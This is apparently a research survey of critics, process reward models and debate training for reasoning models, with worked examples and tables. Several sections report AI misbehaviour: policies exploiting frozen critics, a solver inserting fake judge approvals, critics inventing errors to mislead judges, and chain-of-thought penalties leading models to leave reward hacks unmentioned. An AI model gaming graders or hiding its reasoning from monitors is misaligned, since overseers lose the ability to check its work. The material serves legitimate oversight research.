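| Method and policy | Before training | No critic | Frozen critic | Updated critic |
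|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 54.6 | 57.5 | 29.2 | 58.0 |
| Cooper, Llama-3.2-1B | 38.5 | 42.2 | 24.8 | 42.7 |
| ECHO, Qwen3-4B | 7.8 | 70.6 | 69.5 | 77.9 |
| ECHO, Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2 | 74.1 | 73.0 | 79.0 |

(Hong and colleagues print 38.9 as the average for Qwen with a frozen critic, but the five scores they list average 29.2.)

With Cooper's frozen critic, the training reward climbed to nearly 1 while the policy's accuracy collapsed, even though the critic was given the right answer. Updating the critic prevented this, but barely changed its score on a fixed benchmark, which was 89.4% before training and stayed near 89.7% throughout. The updates apparently mattered for the unusual solutions the policy produces during training, which a fixed benchmark wouldn't contain. But the updated critic beat the simple answer check by only half a point, so a developer with reference answers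 gained little from having a critic.

In ECHO, the reward came from task scores, so the policy couldn't raise its reward by fooling a frozen critic, though the critic could still give bad advice. On average, the agents did slightly worse with a frozen critic than with none. On the science tasks, Qwen3-4B scored 68.6 with a frozen critic, 79.1 with none and 82.9 with an updated one. Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnose failed attempts from early, middle and late in training. The most common causes of failure shifted in all four environments, which fits their explanation that the frozen critic's advice had become outdated.

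However, freezing the critic from the start also meant it never learned to write useful critiques for these tasks. To isolate the effect of outdated advice, the researchers would need to train a critic alongside an early version of the policy and then freeze it.

### Step scores learned from outcomes

Both of those critics judged whole attempts. A step-level critic needs a label for each step, and *ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives these labels from the outcome of the task. Its agents answer questions that require several searches. For each action, the critic writes three criteria and scores the action on each, and the average is the step score. Training pushes the step scores to add up to the outcome, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

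This rule doesn't determine how much credit each step gets. In a successful three-step attempt, scores of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 satisfy it, and so do scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The critic can learn which steps matter only by comparing many attempts. If an agent guesses correctly without finding any evidence, the scores still have to add up to 1, so a bad step gets a low score only if such steps usually lead to failure.

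The resulting policies answered 1.6 to 10 percentage points more questions correctly than policies trained with a PRM that stayed frozen during reinforcement learning. That PRM also learned its scores by a different method, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of updating.

Tian and colleagues also varied the critic's size, which is more relevant to a policy that outperforms its critic. A 4-billion-parameter policy reached 42.8% accuracy with either a 0.6-billion or a 4-billion-parameter critic, and 42.0% with an 8-billion-parameter one. With 500 test questions, these differences are too small to mean much, but accuracy was no lower with the smallest critic, which had less than a sixth of the policy's parameters. The critic did have a lot of help, since GPT-5.4 wrote the step scores for its initial training and reference answers were used to correct it from then on.

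### Errors planted on purpose

Step labels can also come from inserting errors into correct solutions. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter generator to rewrite correct steps as wrong ones, and a PRM of the same size to detect them. The generator earns 1 for a wrong step that the PRM accepts, 0 for one that it detects, and −1 if the step is still correct. A program assigns the labels by comparing the new step with the original, using algebra, numerical tests and measures of similarity.

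The errors became more sophisticated during training. In one problem, someone rolls a die and then changes some of its numbers depending on the result. Early on, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later, it calculated the probability in each case correctly but averaged the two without weighting them. One case was twice as likely as the other, so it answered 1/4 instead of 2/9.

Juneja and colleagues then used the finished PRM to guide much larger models, with up to 120 billion parameters. They report that a PRM trained on fixed data became less useful as the models grew, while theirs did not. But that claim depends on an average of 72.6 for one model, and the five scores behind it average 79.9. Using plain averages of the scores, their PRM leads the strongest fixed-data PRM by 1.8 to 2.9 points, with no clear trend by model size.

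The PRM also served as a frozen reward for training a 12-billion-parameter policy. The policy's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 76.8% to 86.8%, compared with 83.0% using the fixed-data PRM and 80.0% when rewarding correct final answers. This is a rare case of a policy improving under a step-level critic smaller than itself. But only one policy size was tested, and nobody graded the steps, so the result doesn't show what happened to the errors that remained.

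The PRM still missed some errors, especially theorems applied where their conditions didn't hold. In one example, a solver applied a test for alternating series to a series whose terms didn't alternate in sign. Juneja and colleagues think their generator rarely produced errors of this kind. The labeling program also accepted only small edits to a reference step, so the PRM was never trained on a flawed argument that took a different approach from the reference solution.

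### When no trusted party can solve the problem

A problem that nobody can solve has no reference answer or solution, so developers cannot directly apply the methods behind Cooper, the prover–verifier games and the planted errors. They could still train a critic on solvable problems and hope that it generalizes to harder ones. Kirchner and colleagues suggest this possibility but tested only one dataset of easy problems.

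Task outcomes remain usable when they can be tested directly. For example, we can measure how fast a program runs, whether or not a person could have written it. ARCO and ECHO could work in such settings, although any flaw in the test would affect both, and ARCO would still reward bad reasoning that happens to succeed. Most mathematical arguments have no such test, though a computer can check some proofs.

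Developers can also get labels from other models. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes CoVerRL, a method that treats the policy's most common answer as correct. This fails on the problems where a critic would be most useful. If 30% of a policy's attempts reach the right answer and 40% make the same mistake, the method labels the mistake as correct and the right answer as wrong.

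*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model to decide whether each critique of a piece of writing or a research report identified a real weakness and led to an improvement. Updating the critic worked better than keeping it fixed, and an 8-billion-parameter policy's score on a writing benchmark rose from 72.3 to 76.7. But the critic can only learn to detect weaknesses that the judge recognizes.

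The most durable labels are probably specific flaws that someone else can confirm, like the miscount in the ball problem. Experts or a meta-verifier can often confirm such a flaw in a proof they could never have written. But these labels can only show that a solution is wrong. Finding no flaw doesn't show that a solution is right, because an obfuscated argument may be wrong without having a flaw that anyone can point to.

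DeepSeek's automatic procedure labels a proof as correct when its checks find no flaws, whether or not it has any. It would be safer to leave those proofs unlabeled or have experts audit a sample. If 2% of the accepted proofs were wrong, experts would need to audit about 150 to have a 95% chance of finding a wrong one. Even then, they would catch only flaws they could recognize, and the policy itself might be the best source of those.

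## Training the policy to criticize itself before a weaker judge

If the policy is the best available critic of its own work, developers can train it to report the flaws it finds. The same model writes a solution in one role and criticizes it in another, and a weaker model judges the exchange. The critic can improve as the policy improves. The judge stays weak, but it can check a specific objection instead of searching the whole solution for errors.

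*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) originally proposed debate in this form, as a way to train models. OpenAI hoped that properly trained debaters would behave well even when their capabilities far exceeded the judge's. Most later experiments tested only whether debates help a judge. For example, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. A training method also has to improve the policy's solutions, because those are what the developer wants.

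### One model in two roles

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in August 2026. Their policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those in the AIME competition, and the judge could solve about 66% of them. The policy started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so a weaker reasoner supervised a stronger one for most of the training.

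1. The policy, as solver, writes a solution. It reasons privately first, and only the finished solution is visible to the others.
2. The policy, as critic, reads the problem and the solution and writes a critique. Depending on the run, the limit is 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for going over.
3. The judge reads everything visible and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
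4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favor, and the critic gets the rest. If six of the eight votes favor the solver, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25.
5. Both roles update the same weights.

The two rewards always add up to 1, so the critic earns more by attacking every solution, including correct ones. One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and the critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end. Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie, because the developer would use only the solver's first answer after training.

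Two other methods served as comparisons. In judge-only training, the judge saw the solution without a critique. In the other, the reward came from the true answers, which the self-critique method and judge-only training used only for measurement.

### How they measured the judge

To track exploitation, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

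MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

*TP* is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, and *FN* is the number it rejects. *FP* is the number of wrong solutions it accepts, and *TN* is the number it rejects. The table applies the formula to three imaginary judges, each grading 70 correct solutions and 30 wrong ones.

| Judge | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Missed share | MCC |
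|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65 | 10 | 33% | 0.63 |
| Exploited by the solver | 70 | 27 | 90% | 0.27 |
| Strict | 56 | 3 | 10% | 0.65 |

The exploited judge still gives the right verdict 73% of the time, but its MCC is low because approving everything would be right 70% of the time. However, the ordinary and strict judges have nearly the same MCC even though one misses more than three times as many errors as the other. A stable MCC therefore doesn't show that the share of errors missed stayed the same.

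### After the peak

The table shows the highest accuracy each method reached on problems held out from training.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Adding the critic gained only 2 points, which closed about 45% of the gap between judge-only training and training on true answers. The 45% is rough because the 77.3% comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% chance that the critic raised the peak, but warn that this is overconfident because they counted repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

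The two methods differed more after accuracy peaked. In judge-only training, the reward kept rising while accuracy and the judge's MCC fell steadily. With a critic, accuracy leveled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed near its peak, and the MCC held up for much longer. Developers need true answers to find the peak, and if they had those, they could train on them directly. On tasks without an answer key, a method whose accuracy stays near its peak is therefore more useful than one with a slightly higher peak followed by a decline.

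The judge-only policy learned the crude trick of adding comments to its solutions written as if by the judge or an approving critic. About 90% of its responses contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

The trick could hide ordinary mathematical errors. In one problem, an office boss puts nine letters on a pile in numerical order during the day, and a secretary types the top one whenever there is time. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The solver reasoned that any of letters 1 to 7 could remain and that letter 9 would always be typed next, which gives 2⁷, or 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it late in the afternoon. If *k* of the first seven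 letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possible orders instead of one, and the total is 704. The solver followed its mistake with invented remarks that the logic was sound, and the judge repeated the argument and accepted it.

With a critic, these impersonations did not appear, although the solver still took unjustified shortcuts. In one case it minimized an expression by using a value that the variables could never reach. The critic, limited to 100 words, explained that an equation that must have three real roots has only one at that value. The judge checked this and rejected the solution. On another problem, the critic invented an objection to a correct solution, but the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed it.

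Part of the stability may come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for the runs with a critic, and only half of each batch trained the solver. After the same number of steps, the solver in those runs had probably changed less than the judge-only one. A judge-only run at the lower rate would show how much this matters. Slower training is unlikely to explain all of the stability, because the solver seems to have stopped improving well before the end of training without its accuracy collapsing.

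The critic may have stopped improving even sooner. Kenton and colleagues matched solvers against critics from slightly different points in training. The critics' win rate against the same solver rose only during roughly the first quarter of training, while solvers kept improving until about 40% of the way through. So sharing weights doesn't guarantee that the critic keeps up with the solver.

### A weaker judge and an extra round

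Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. It could no longer solve most problems on its own, which widened the gap between judge and policy.

Exploitation was fastest without a critic, slower with one, and slowest when the solver could also reply to the critique. With the reply, accuracy under the weakened judge was nearly the same as under the standard judge with a single critique. The reply made no difference with the standard judge, whose verdicts had stayed reliable without it.

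The critiques were often poor. Before the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and wrote in bold and capitals. The judge was easily swayed. When the solver could reply, it also used capitals and accusations, but the judge focused more on the mathematics. Kenton and colleagues call the extra round a tentative success, though neither role argued as they had hoped.

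They also told the solver to give convincing wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. When they told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, the critic kept inventing arithmetic errors despite training. This fits the rewards, because a solver gains from solving the problem, while a critic facing a correct solution gains only if the judge believes something false.

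### Critics that exploit the judge

The word limits were essential. In early experiments without them, the critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favored long arguments. The solver's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues now think that debate training teaches the players to exploit the judge by default, unless developers restrict them.

This failure is the opposite of those in earlier sections. A judge that always sides with the critic accepts no wrong solutions, but the solver learns nothing from it because correct solutions also receive zero reward.

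The critic also has the advantage of going second, because it can adapt its attack to the solution while the solver has to prepare for any attack. Limiting the critique's length offsets this advantage and could protect the judge from empty persuasion. But a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain, so the limit could also keep the judge from recognizing the errors that most need explaining.

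In a concurrent 2026 experiment, the critic learned to exploit the judge, but the solver still improved. Qwen3-30B-A3B played both solver and critic on competition mathematics before a much smaller judge, Llama-3.1-8B. In the version where the solver could reply, the critic learned to call a solution correct at first and then attack it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer answer. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, and its accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 steps. The same happened more slowly with a stronger judge. The solver's accuracy nevertheless kept rising, and with the weaker judge it ended higher than in judge-only training.

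These results are compatible because training depends on which solutions get more reward, not on whether the judge is usually right. If a judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, it rejects most correct solutions, but they still get four times as much reward on average as wrong ones.

That experiment used a single random seed. Kenton and colleagues also point out that its policy had already mastered most of the problems, which they think is why the researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Accuracy could therefore have risen partly because the policy recovered skills it already had. In Kenton and colleagues' own experiments, the policy still had room to improve at both solving and criticizing.

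### The difficulty of passing on what the critic knows

To find out whether the critic could do better, Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and trained the critic with true labels. They rewarded it in one of two ways:

- **For its own verdict:** the critic earned reward for correctly classifying the solution as right or wrong. It learned to do this reasonably well.
- **For the judge's verdict:** the critic earned reward when the judge reached the correct conclusion after reading the critique. It improved only slowly.

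The policy could learn to recognize many errors that it struggled to explain to the judge. The judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge may have tended to stick with its initial verdicts. In either case, a critic that keeps up with the policy helps only if the judge's verdicts reflect the errors it finds. Otherwise, some errors the policy recognizes could survive because the judge rejects correct objections.

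This task was harder than ordinary debate in one respect, because the critic also had to defend correct solutions. Learning was slow even though the task removed the incentive to lie.

### When a critique improves the verdict

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied this problem without any training. A stronger model wrote a solution, a second copy of that model agreed or disagreed with it and explained why, and a weaker judge then gave a verdict. An updated account, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), adds mathematics to the original tests on programming and visual logic puzzles.

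The table compares the judge's verdicts on the solution alone with its verdicts after reading one critique. Macro-F1, the score used, gives equal weight to verdicts on correct and wrong solutions, and a perfect judge scores 1.

| Task | Policy | Judge | Solution alone | With one critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
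| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The critique helped in the top four rows and made little difference in the others. Elasky and colleagues count a fifth success, gpt-oss on mathematics, because they mainly compare against a judge that also reads the solver's defense of its answer. That defense lowered the judge's score from 0.75 to 0.68, so the gain there only reversed that loss. For judge-only training like that of Kenton and colleagues, a judge that reads only the solution is the better comparison.

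From the original five pairings on code and logic, Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critique helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critique instead of just summarizing it. The generation–verification gap doesn't predict which pairs benefit. Every policy was better at checking solutions than at writing them, including the two whose critiques didn't help.

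The judges in those two pairs checked less once a critic was present. gpt-oss-20b worked through the problem in 82% of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed without a critic, compared with 31% after a full debate. In the three pairs that benefited from debate, the judges nearly always did their own checking. Debate lowered the missed share in these pairs by 7 to 10 points compared with the solver's defense alone, and false rejections stayed about the same.

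A judge that does its own checking may still mostly follow the critic. Qwen3.5-35B worked through the problem in 98% of reviewed correct verdicts on code, yet its recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Critics err more often on hard problems, which explains some of this drop, but the later account describes much of the judges' behavior as probably rubber-stamping. A judge that rubber-stamps is only as reliable as the critic, and debate training rewards the critic for misleading it.

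The logic puzzle results are the best evidence that a critique can help a much weaker judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles and its judge only 12.5%, but one critique raised the judge's score from 0.72 to 0.90. This test did not reward the critic for deceiving the judge, so the result may not hold after training.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) suggests that argument may be the wrong format for very weak judges. In one pair of models, the weakest judge did 6.3% better when the models worked through their disagreement together than when they debated, while stronger judges did about 3% worse. The pattern needs testing on more pairs, but it fits the weakened judge's difficulty with aggressive critiques.

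### Does the critic need training?

The research group Arcadia Alignment found little benefit from optimizing the critic. It simulated debate training by selecting among sampled solutions and critiques. For each of 28 problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker judge scored every pairing of solution and critique. The researchers could then strengthen the solver by picking the solution that scored best after criticism, or strengthen the critic by picking the critique that lowered a solution's score the most.

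On programming problems, picking solutions by the judge's score alone made accuracy fall as selection pressure increased. Adding an ordinary critique reversed this trend. Picking the most damaging of ten critiques was almost no better than using an ordinary one on programming problems, logic puzzles, or formal proofs. Adding a reply from the solver improved accuracy on programming and logic but lowered it on formal proofs, where giving the solver more time to think worked better than debate.

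One programming example shows how a damaging critique can be wrong. The solver had guessed a formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a network. For three points in a line, starting from the middle, the formula gives 6. One critique also gave 6 and described the match as accidental, and the judge still gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. Another gave 4, and the judge's estimate dropped to zero. The researchers present the second critique as a successful counterexample, but the correct average is 5, because the first move reaches one end and getting from there to the other end takes 4 more moves on average. The formula is wrong, so the judge reached the right verdict, but from a false calculation.

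The finding that critics need no optimization conflicts with preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, in which a frozen critic did no better than no critic. The results may differ because selection can only choose among solutions that the original model already writes, one problem at a time, while training can teach the solver a trick that works against the same critic on every problem. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect such general tricks, and its small number of problems could also hide a modest benefit from optimizing the critic.

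Other results from Kenton and colleagues suggest that general tricks matter. Gains from training on a judge's rewards carried over to new problems much better than gains from training on true answers. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one problem to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific. A policy may therefore learn a widely effective exploit from only a few exploitable problems.

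### How far the results reach

No one has yet shown that debate training can supervise individual steps. A critique may point to a particular step, but the judge rules only on the final answer, and accuracy measures only that. Ruling only on the answer can make the judge's job harder, because a flawed step doesn't prove that the answer is wrong, and the judge may have to solve the problem to be sure.

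Kenton and colleagues tried one format that resembles step-level supervision. They used no critic and had the solver write short numbered steps so that the judge could check them in order. Accuracy peaked lower than in ordinary judge-only training and then fell faster. This shows that dividing a solution into steps doesn't by itself prevent accuracy from falling, though it doesn't test step-level rewards, because the judge still gave a single verdict.

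The gap in ability was also modest. The judge solved about 67% of the held-out problems on its own, and the best policy trained with a critic solved about 75%. The two models came from the same family. A judge that can't follow the mathematics at all would depend much more on the critic's honesty.

Self-criticism also can't catch some errors. If the policy learned an error because the judge accepts it, the policy may be able to recognize the error and expose it when acting as the critic. If the policy can't tell that a lemma is false, its critic probably can't either. An obfuscated argument could contain a flaw that neither role can locate. As training removes the errors that the critic can explain, the remaining ones should increasingly be those that the policy can't detect or can't demonstrate to the judge. Kenton and colleagues didn't sort the remaining errors this way.

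The method depends on the model trying to win in both roles. Kenton and colleagues note that two copies of an already misaligned model could cooperate to fool the judge. They therefore propose debate for training models that don't yet collude, and advise against relying on it to control an untrusted model that hasn't been trained this way.

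## What frontier developers report about supervising and checking reasoning

The companies that train the strongest reasoning models rarely publish controlled comparisons of critics. They do report which methods they dropped and what accidentally went wrong. Some of their models now produce proofs that few people could check by hand.

### Why DeepSeek gave up on process reward models

DeepSeek released R1, an early reasoning model with public weights, in January 2025. Its report on the model lists PRMs among the attempts that failed, for three reasons:

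- General reasoning has no obvious unit that counts as one step.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Labels from a model may be poor, and people can't label enough steps.
- A policy will exploit a learned PRM, and retraining the PRM takes extra computing power and complicates the whole process.

Defining a step is especially hard when a model revises its reasoning as it writes. On the ball problem, a policy might write that 5 outcomes qualify, then change the count to 10 because Bob has two balls of the matching color. A critic that marks down the first count penalizes a mistake that the policy later fixes.

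DeepSeek found PRMs useful for ranking finished solutions and guiding search, but concluded that in large-scale reinforcement learning the benefit didn't justify the extra computation. It instead used simple rules for mathematics and code, such as comparing the final answer with a key or running the program on tests. R1-Zero, an experimental version trained with only such rules as the reward, went from solving 15.6% of the 2024 AIME problems to 71.0%.

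Step grades were therefore unnecessary on problems with an answer key. The report gives no results from the failed PRM runs, so we can't tell how much of the trouble came from exploitation rather than poor labels or cost. Controlled studies have since shown policies exploiting PRMs, though with smaller models. DeepSeek also had trouble with the learned reward models it used for qualities such as helpfulness, which no rule can check. A later version of the report says that, in one stage, DeepSeek used these models only for the last 400 of 1,700 training steps because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

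Ten months after R1, DeepSeek accepted the burden of retraining a learned grader for DeepSeekMath-V2. The grader scored whole proofs, so DeepSeek didn't have to define what counts as a step.

### Graders that see the private reasoning

Reasoning models usually work through a problem in a long chain of thought, which users may never see, and then present a solution. A critic could grade either one. Developers have become wary of grading the chain of thought because they also rely on it to find out what a model is doing, and a model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to write whatever scores well.

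Some frontier developers have graded chains of thought by mistake. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses a case at OpenAI, where language models scored transcripts and the scores fed into the reward. In some of the training for recent models, these graders could see the policy's chain of thought. The review adds that Anthropic made similar mistakes with Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI presented evidence that its mistake had not made the models harder to monitor, and the reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis.

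Google found clearer damage. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means reward hacking, such as writing code that passes the tests without doing the task. The measurements come from the model's safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of training:

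- Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent.
- Features of the solutions that go with hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

It is tempting to read the 61% as a fall in openly taken shortcuts, but it measures vocabulary. If the number of hacks grew by the same 26% as the features that go with them, then for every 100 hacks at the start:

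| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks it didn't mention | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On that assumption, openly taken shortcuts fell by only about 10%, while silent ones roughly quadrupled. The rest of the drop in vocabulary would need another explanation. For example, the model may have written less about each shortcut, or stopped discussing shortcuts it considered but didn't take.

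The report included something close to a control, which is unusual for a developer's report. In a comparable run where the graders could no longer see the reasoning, hack-related language stayed roughly constant, so the penalty likely suppressed that language in the penalized run. But the run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

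### How a penalty changes the words and leaves the behavior

To see why this happens, suppose an honest attempt at a programming task succeeds 30% of the time, while a shortcut always passes the tests. Passing earns a reward of 1, and the grader subtracts 0.8 whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut.

| What the policy does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
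|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Shortcut, mentioned in the reasoning | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The penalty makes an honest attempt earn more than an openly stated shortcut, so it may help at first. But an unstated shortcut still earns the most, however large the penalty. In Google's run, the policy already left one hack in nine unstated before the penalty had any effect, so training had unstated hacks to reinforce. A penalty based on the solution, such as subtracting 0.8 for code that special-cases the tests, would lower the reward for both kinds of shortcut, so the honest attempt would earn the most.

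A better critic could catch a blind spot like the miscount in the ball problem, because the error appears in the reasoning, but improving the critic doesn't help when the policy leaves out the incriminating step. In Google's run, even a critic that caught every hack mentioned in the reasoning would have missed 11.2% of the hacks at the start and 36.4% at the end, because the policy mentioned a smaller share of them.

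Google could still count the silent hacks because they left traces in the solutions. So the damage depends on what the text is for. A written proof is the product itself, so a strict critic can reject it if the policy leaves out a necessary step. A chain of thought is mostly evidence of how the model reached its product, and the product can be complete without it. Google responds by not penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning, according to Dragan and Popa. A developer who does the same can still grade the steps of the finished solution, but gives up process supervision of the chain of thought to keep it informative.

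### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Models may also leave steps out because they no longer need to write them. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied how well models reason when they can't write anything down first. Models with lower perplexity after pretraining, meaning they were better at predicting text, did better at this. Some changes to the architecture also helped.

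This is awkward because pretraining aims to lower perplexity. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of this relationship and argues that all frontier labs should publish their own evidence. draganover also discusses looped transformers, which news reports say OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra. A looped transformer passes its internal state through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation before it writes the next word.

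The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The full study by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, without any written working, solved mathematics problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The estimated limit for the models the institute tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

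These tests measure what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, not how often it skips the writing when it is free to write. A model that gets better answers by writing has a reason to keep writing. Still, OpenAI reports in *Astra*'s system card, quoted in the LessWrong post *astra is hard to monitor*, that the model's chain of thought reveals less about its misbehavior than those of earlier models did.

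A step-level critic can't grade a step that the policy leaves out. If a policy writes only that the answer to the ball problem is 1/6, the critic has no count of outcomes to check and has to solve the problem itself, so it loses the advantage of checking over solving.

Training could make this worse, because the product rule rewards a policy for merging its steps. A weak policy makes more mistakes when it skips its working. A policy that can do 40 minutes of a student's work without writing it out loses much less accuracy, so it can merge more steps before wrong answers outweigh the gain. Nobody has reported testing this on a frontier model.

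Developers can ask the policy to write out the missing steps afterward. This works well for proofs, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it. It works less well when a model recommends an experiment or judges evidence. The explanation may be a sensible argument that had little influence on the choice, in which case a critic's approval of every sentence shows little about the reasoning that produced the recommendation.

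### A checker that doesn't need to be clever

Machine-checked proof avoids both problems. The prover writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every inference follows by fixed rules from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. The kernel couldn't have found the proof itself, but its check doesn't depend on how plausible an argument sounds. A proof with a missing step fails. Barring a bug, the kernel accepts no invalid inferences, however capable the prover is.

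A recent case is the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, an open problem since 2008 about when quantum computers can be much faster than ordinary ones. It concerns polynomials whose inputs are bits and whose values stay between 0 and 1. If such a polynomial has degree *d* and variance *v*, which measures how much its value varies across inputs, the conjecture says that some bit has an influence of at least a fixed power of *v*/*d*, no matter how many bits there are. If this is true, then for all but a small fraction of strings, an ordinary computer can answer a yes-or-no question about the string without reading it exponentially more times than a quantum computer would.

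The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture with a research system running a non-public Anthropic model. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the system had a complete proof on the third day, which Lean accepted. The system later improved the result twice, and Lean accepted the final version too.

In 2019 Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof of the conjecture. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed it, wrote in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that he had not yet studied the proof carefully but that its 19 pages looked "very approachable and clear." The proof turned out to be wrong. He hadn't yet understood the new proof either when he wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), but this time he believed it because it had a Lean certificate and because human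 experts had gone over it and understood it.

A weak overseer is in a similar position, unable to follow the argument but still needing to know whether it is right. A proof that looked clear wasn't enough in 2019, and a policy trained against a learned critic would produce exactly that kind of proof.

### What people still did

The experts in this case were Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, who had proved a special case of the conjecture's prediction in August 2026. They read the full proof, sent PSI comments and wrote a shorter exposition for other specialists. InternetUA's *ШІ за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that the physicist Phiala Shanahan studied the Lean version and that Jim Halverson did an additional check. Halverson was one of the project's leaders, so his check wasn't independent.

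None of this was necessary to confirm the inferences, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the conjecture, because a small change can greatly alter what is proved. The conjecture says that one power of *v*/*d* works for every polynomial. If the formal statement instead let the power depend on the polynomial, Lean would accept a short proof of a trivial theorem, since *v*/*d* is less than 1 and a high enough power of it is smaller than any positive influence.

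Other differences are harmless. PSI's explanation describes a bit's influence in one place as the average change in the polynomial's value when the bit flips, and in another as the average squared change. The changes are never larger than 1, so the average squared change is at most the average change, and it is always at least the square of the average change. Switching between the two therefore changes only the conjecture's unspecified power.

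The ball problem shows how an ordinary mistake can move into the translation to a formal statement. A program could list all 30 outcomes and count those in which the two bags match. If the formal statement treats balls of the same color as interchangeable, the count is 10 and the answer is 1/3. If it requires each bag to end up with its original five balls, the bags match only when the ball Alice moved is returned. The count is then 5, and a machine-checked proof would confirm the wrong answer of 1/6.

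Training a policy with Lean as its reward would reinforce such mistakes if the policy also wrote the statements, since proving an accidentally easy theorem is rewarded as much as proving a hard one. It is safest for people to settle the statement before training or search begins, as they had done many years earlier for the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The risk is greater when a model proposes its own theorems or definitions. Even then, a statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so a person or a weaker critic has much less to read.

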